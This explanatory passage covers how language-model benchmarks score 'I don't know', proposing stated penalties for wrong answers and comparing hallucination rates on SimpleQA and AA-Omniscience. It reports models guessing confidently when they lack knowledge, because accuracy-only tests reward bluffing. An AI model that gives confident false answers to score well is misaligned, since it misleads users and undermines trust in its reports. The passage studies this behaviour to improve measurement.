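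"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading scale may still score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. The new part is that the question states the penalty. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

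p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and at 75% it scores 0. (The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 9 for t = 0.9, and 0 for t = 0, where the score is ordinary accuracy.

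Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty and the model should guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary questions came from abstaining.

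Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the scores without and with the safeguard:

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
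| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models. For each model, a developer would have kept it based on the penalised score but rejected it based on accuracy alone.

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models did not adapt enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

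### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test with a stated threshold differs from normal use. They also accept that a test with hidden penalties could usefully measure whether the model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. An evaluator with a particular product in mind can avoid this difference by stating the penalty in both the product's instructions and the test.

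Once the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, the best policy at every threshold t is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t. Evaluators therefore do not need to find a single penalty that suits both a quiz and a question about the weight limit of a lift. They can test at several thresholds to see whether the model follows the policy. This also gives them several operating points, as stricter and looser prompts do for a classifier, and they can plot accuracy against the share of questions answered at each one.

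A harder problem is that the policy requires the model to know p. Much of the evidence in the earlier sections suggests that its estimate will be too high, and a penalty in the prompt does not improve the estimate. A negative score could mean that the model is overconfident or that it ignored the rule. Asking the model to state its confidence on the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations. So the scoring rule is better supported as a measurement than as a remedy, although it may work better as a remedy if developers train models with it.

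The three categories are crude, as Kalai and colleagues say. They have no place for hedged replies, clarifying questions or replies that leave out a doubtful detail, and they don't separate serious errors from minor ones. Allowing abstention is still better than marking every reply right or wrong.

Calibration error is not enough to evaluate a model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet gives its user only false answers. Penalised scoring addresses this by measuring the model's decision to answer rather than the confidence it attaches to the answer.

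### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures that decision with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that allows models to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it guessed instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers).

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The same firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer.

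The name makes it easy to mistake the 59% for the share of all answers that are wrong. The website Live in the Future made a similar mistake with spring figures for GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.5 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

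The hallucination rate also has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest answers 6% of all questions wrong. One that gets 40% right and guesses on only 20% of the rest answers 12% wrong. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. Like a false-positive rate, the hallucination rate measures only one kind of error at one operating point.

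### Calibration in model reports

Developers' own reports could supply the missing information about confidence, but most don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent reports, all of which cover dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included calibration in 2023, but later releases did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as illustrative, not exhaustive, and say they may have missed isolated cases.

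They argue that the cause is habit rather than difficulty. A calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer, and most benchmarks in these reports already produce the verdict. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence as a gap in method. They think this is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which changes the main score instead of adding another.

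Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues looked at the results, every reported accuracy was below 30% and most models had a calibration error above 70%. A model with similar accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have had about the same calibration error.
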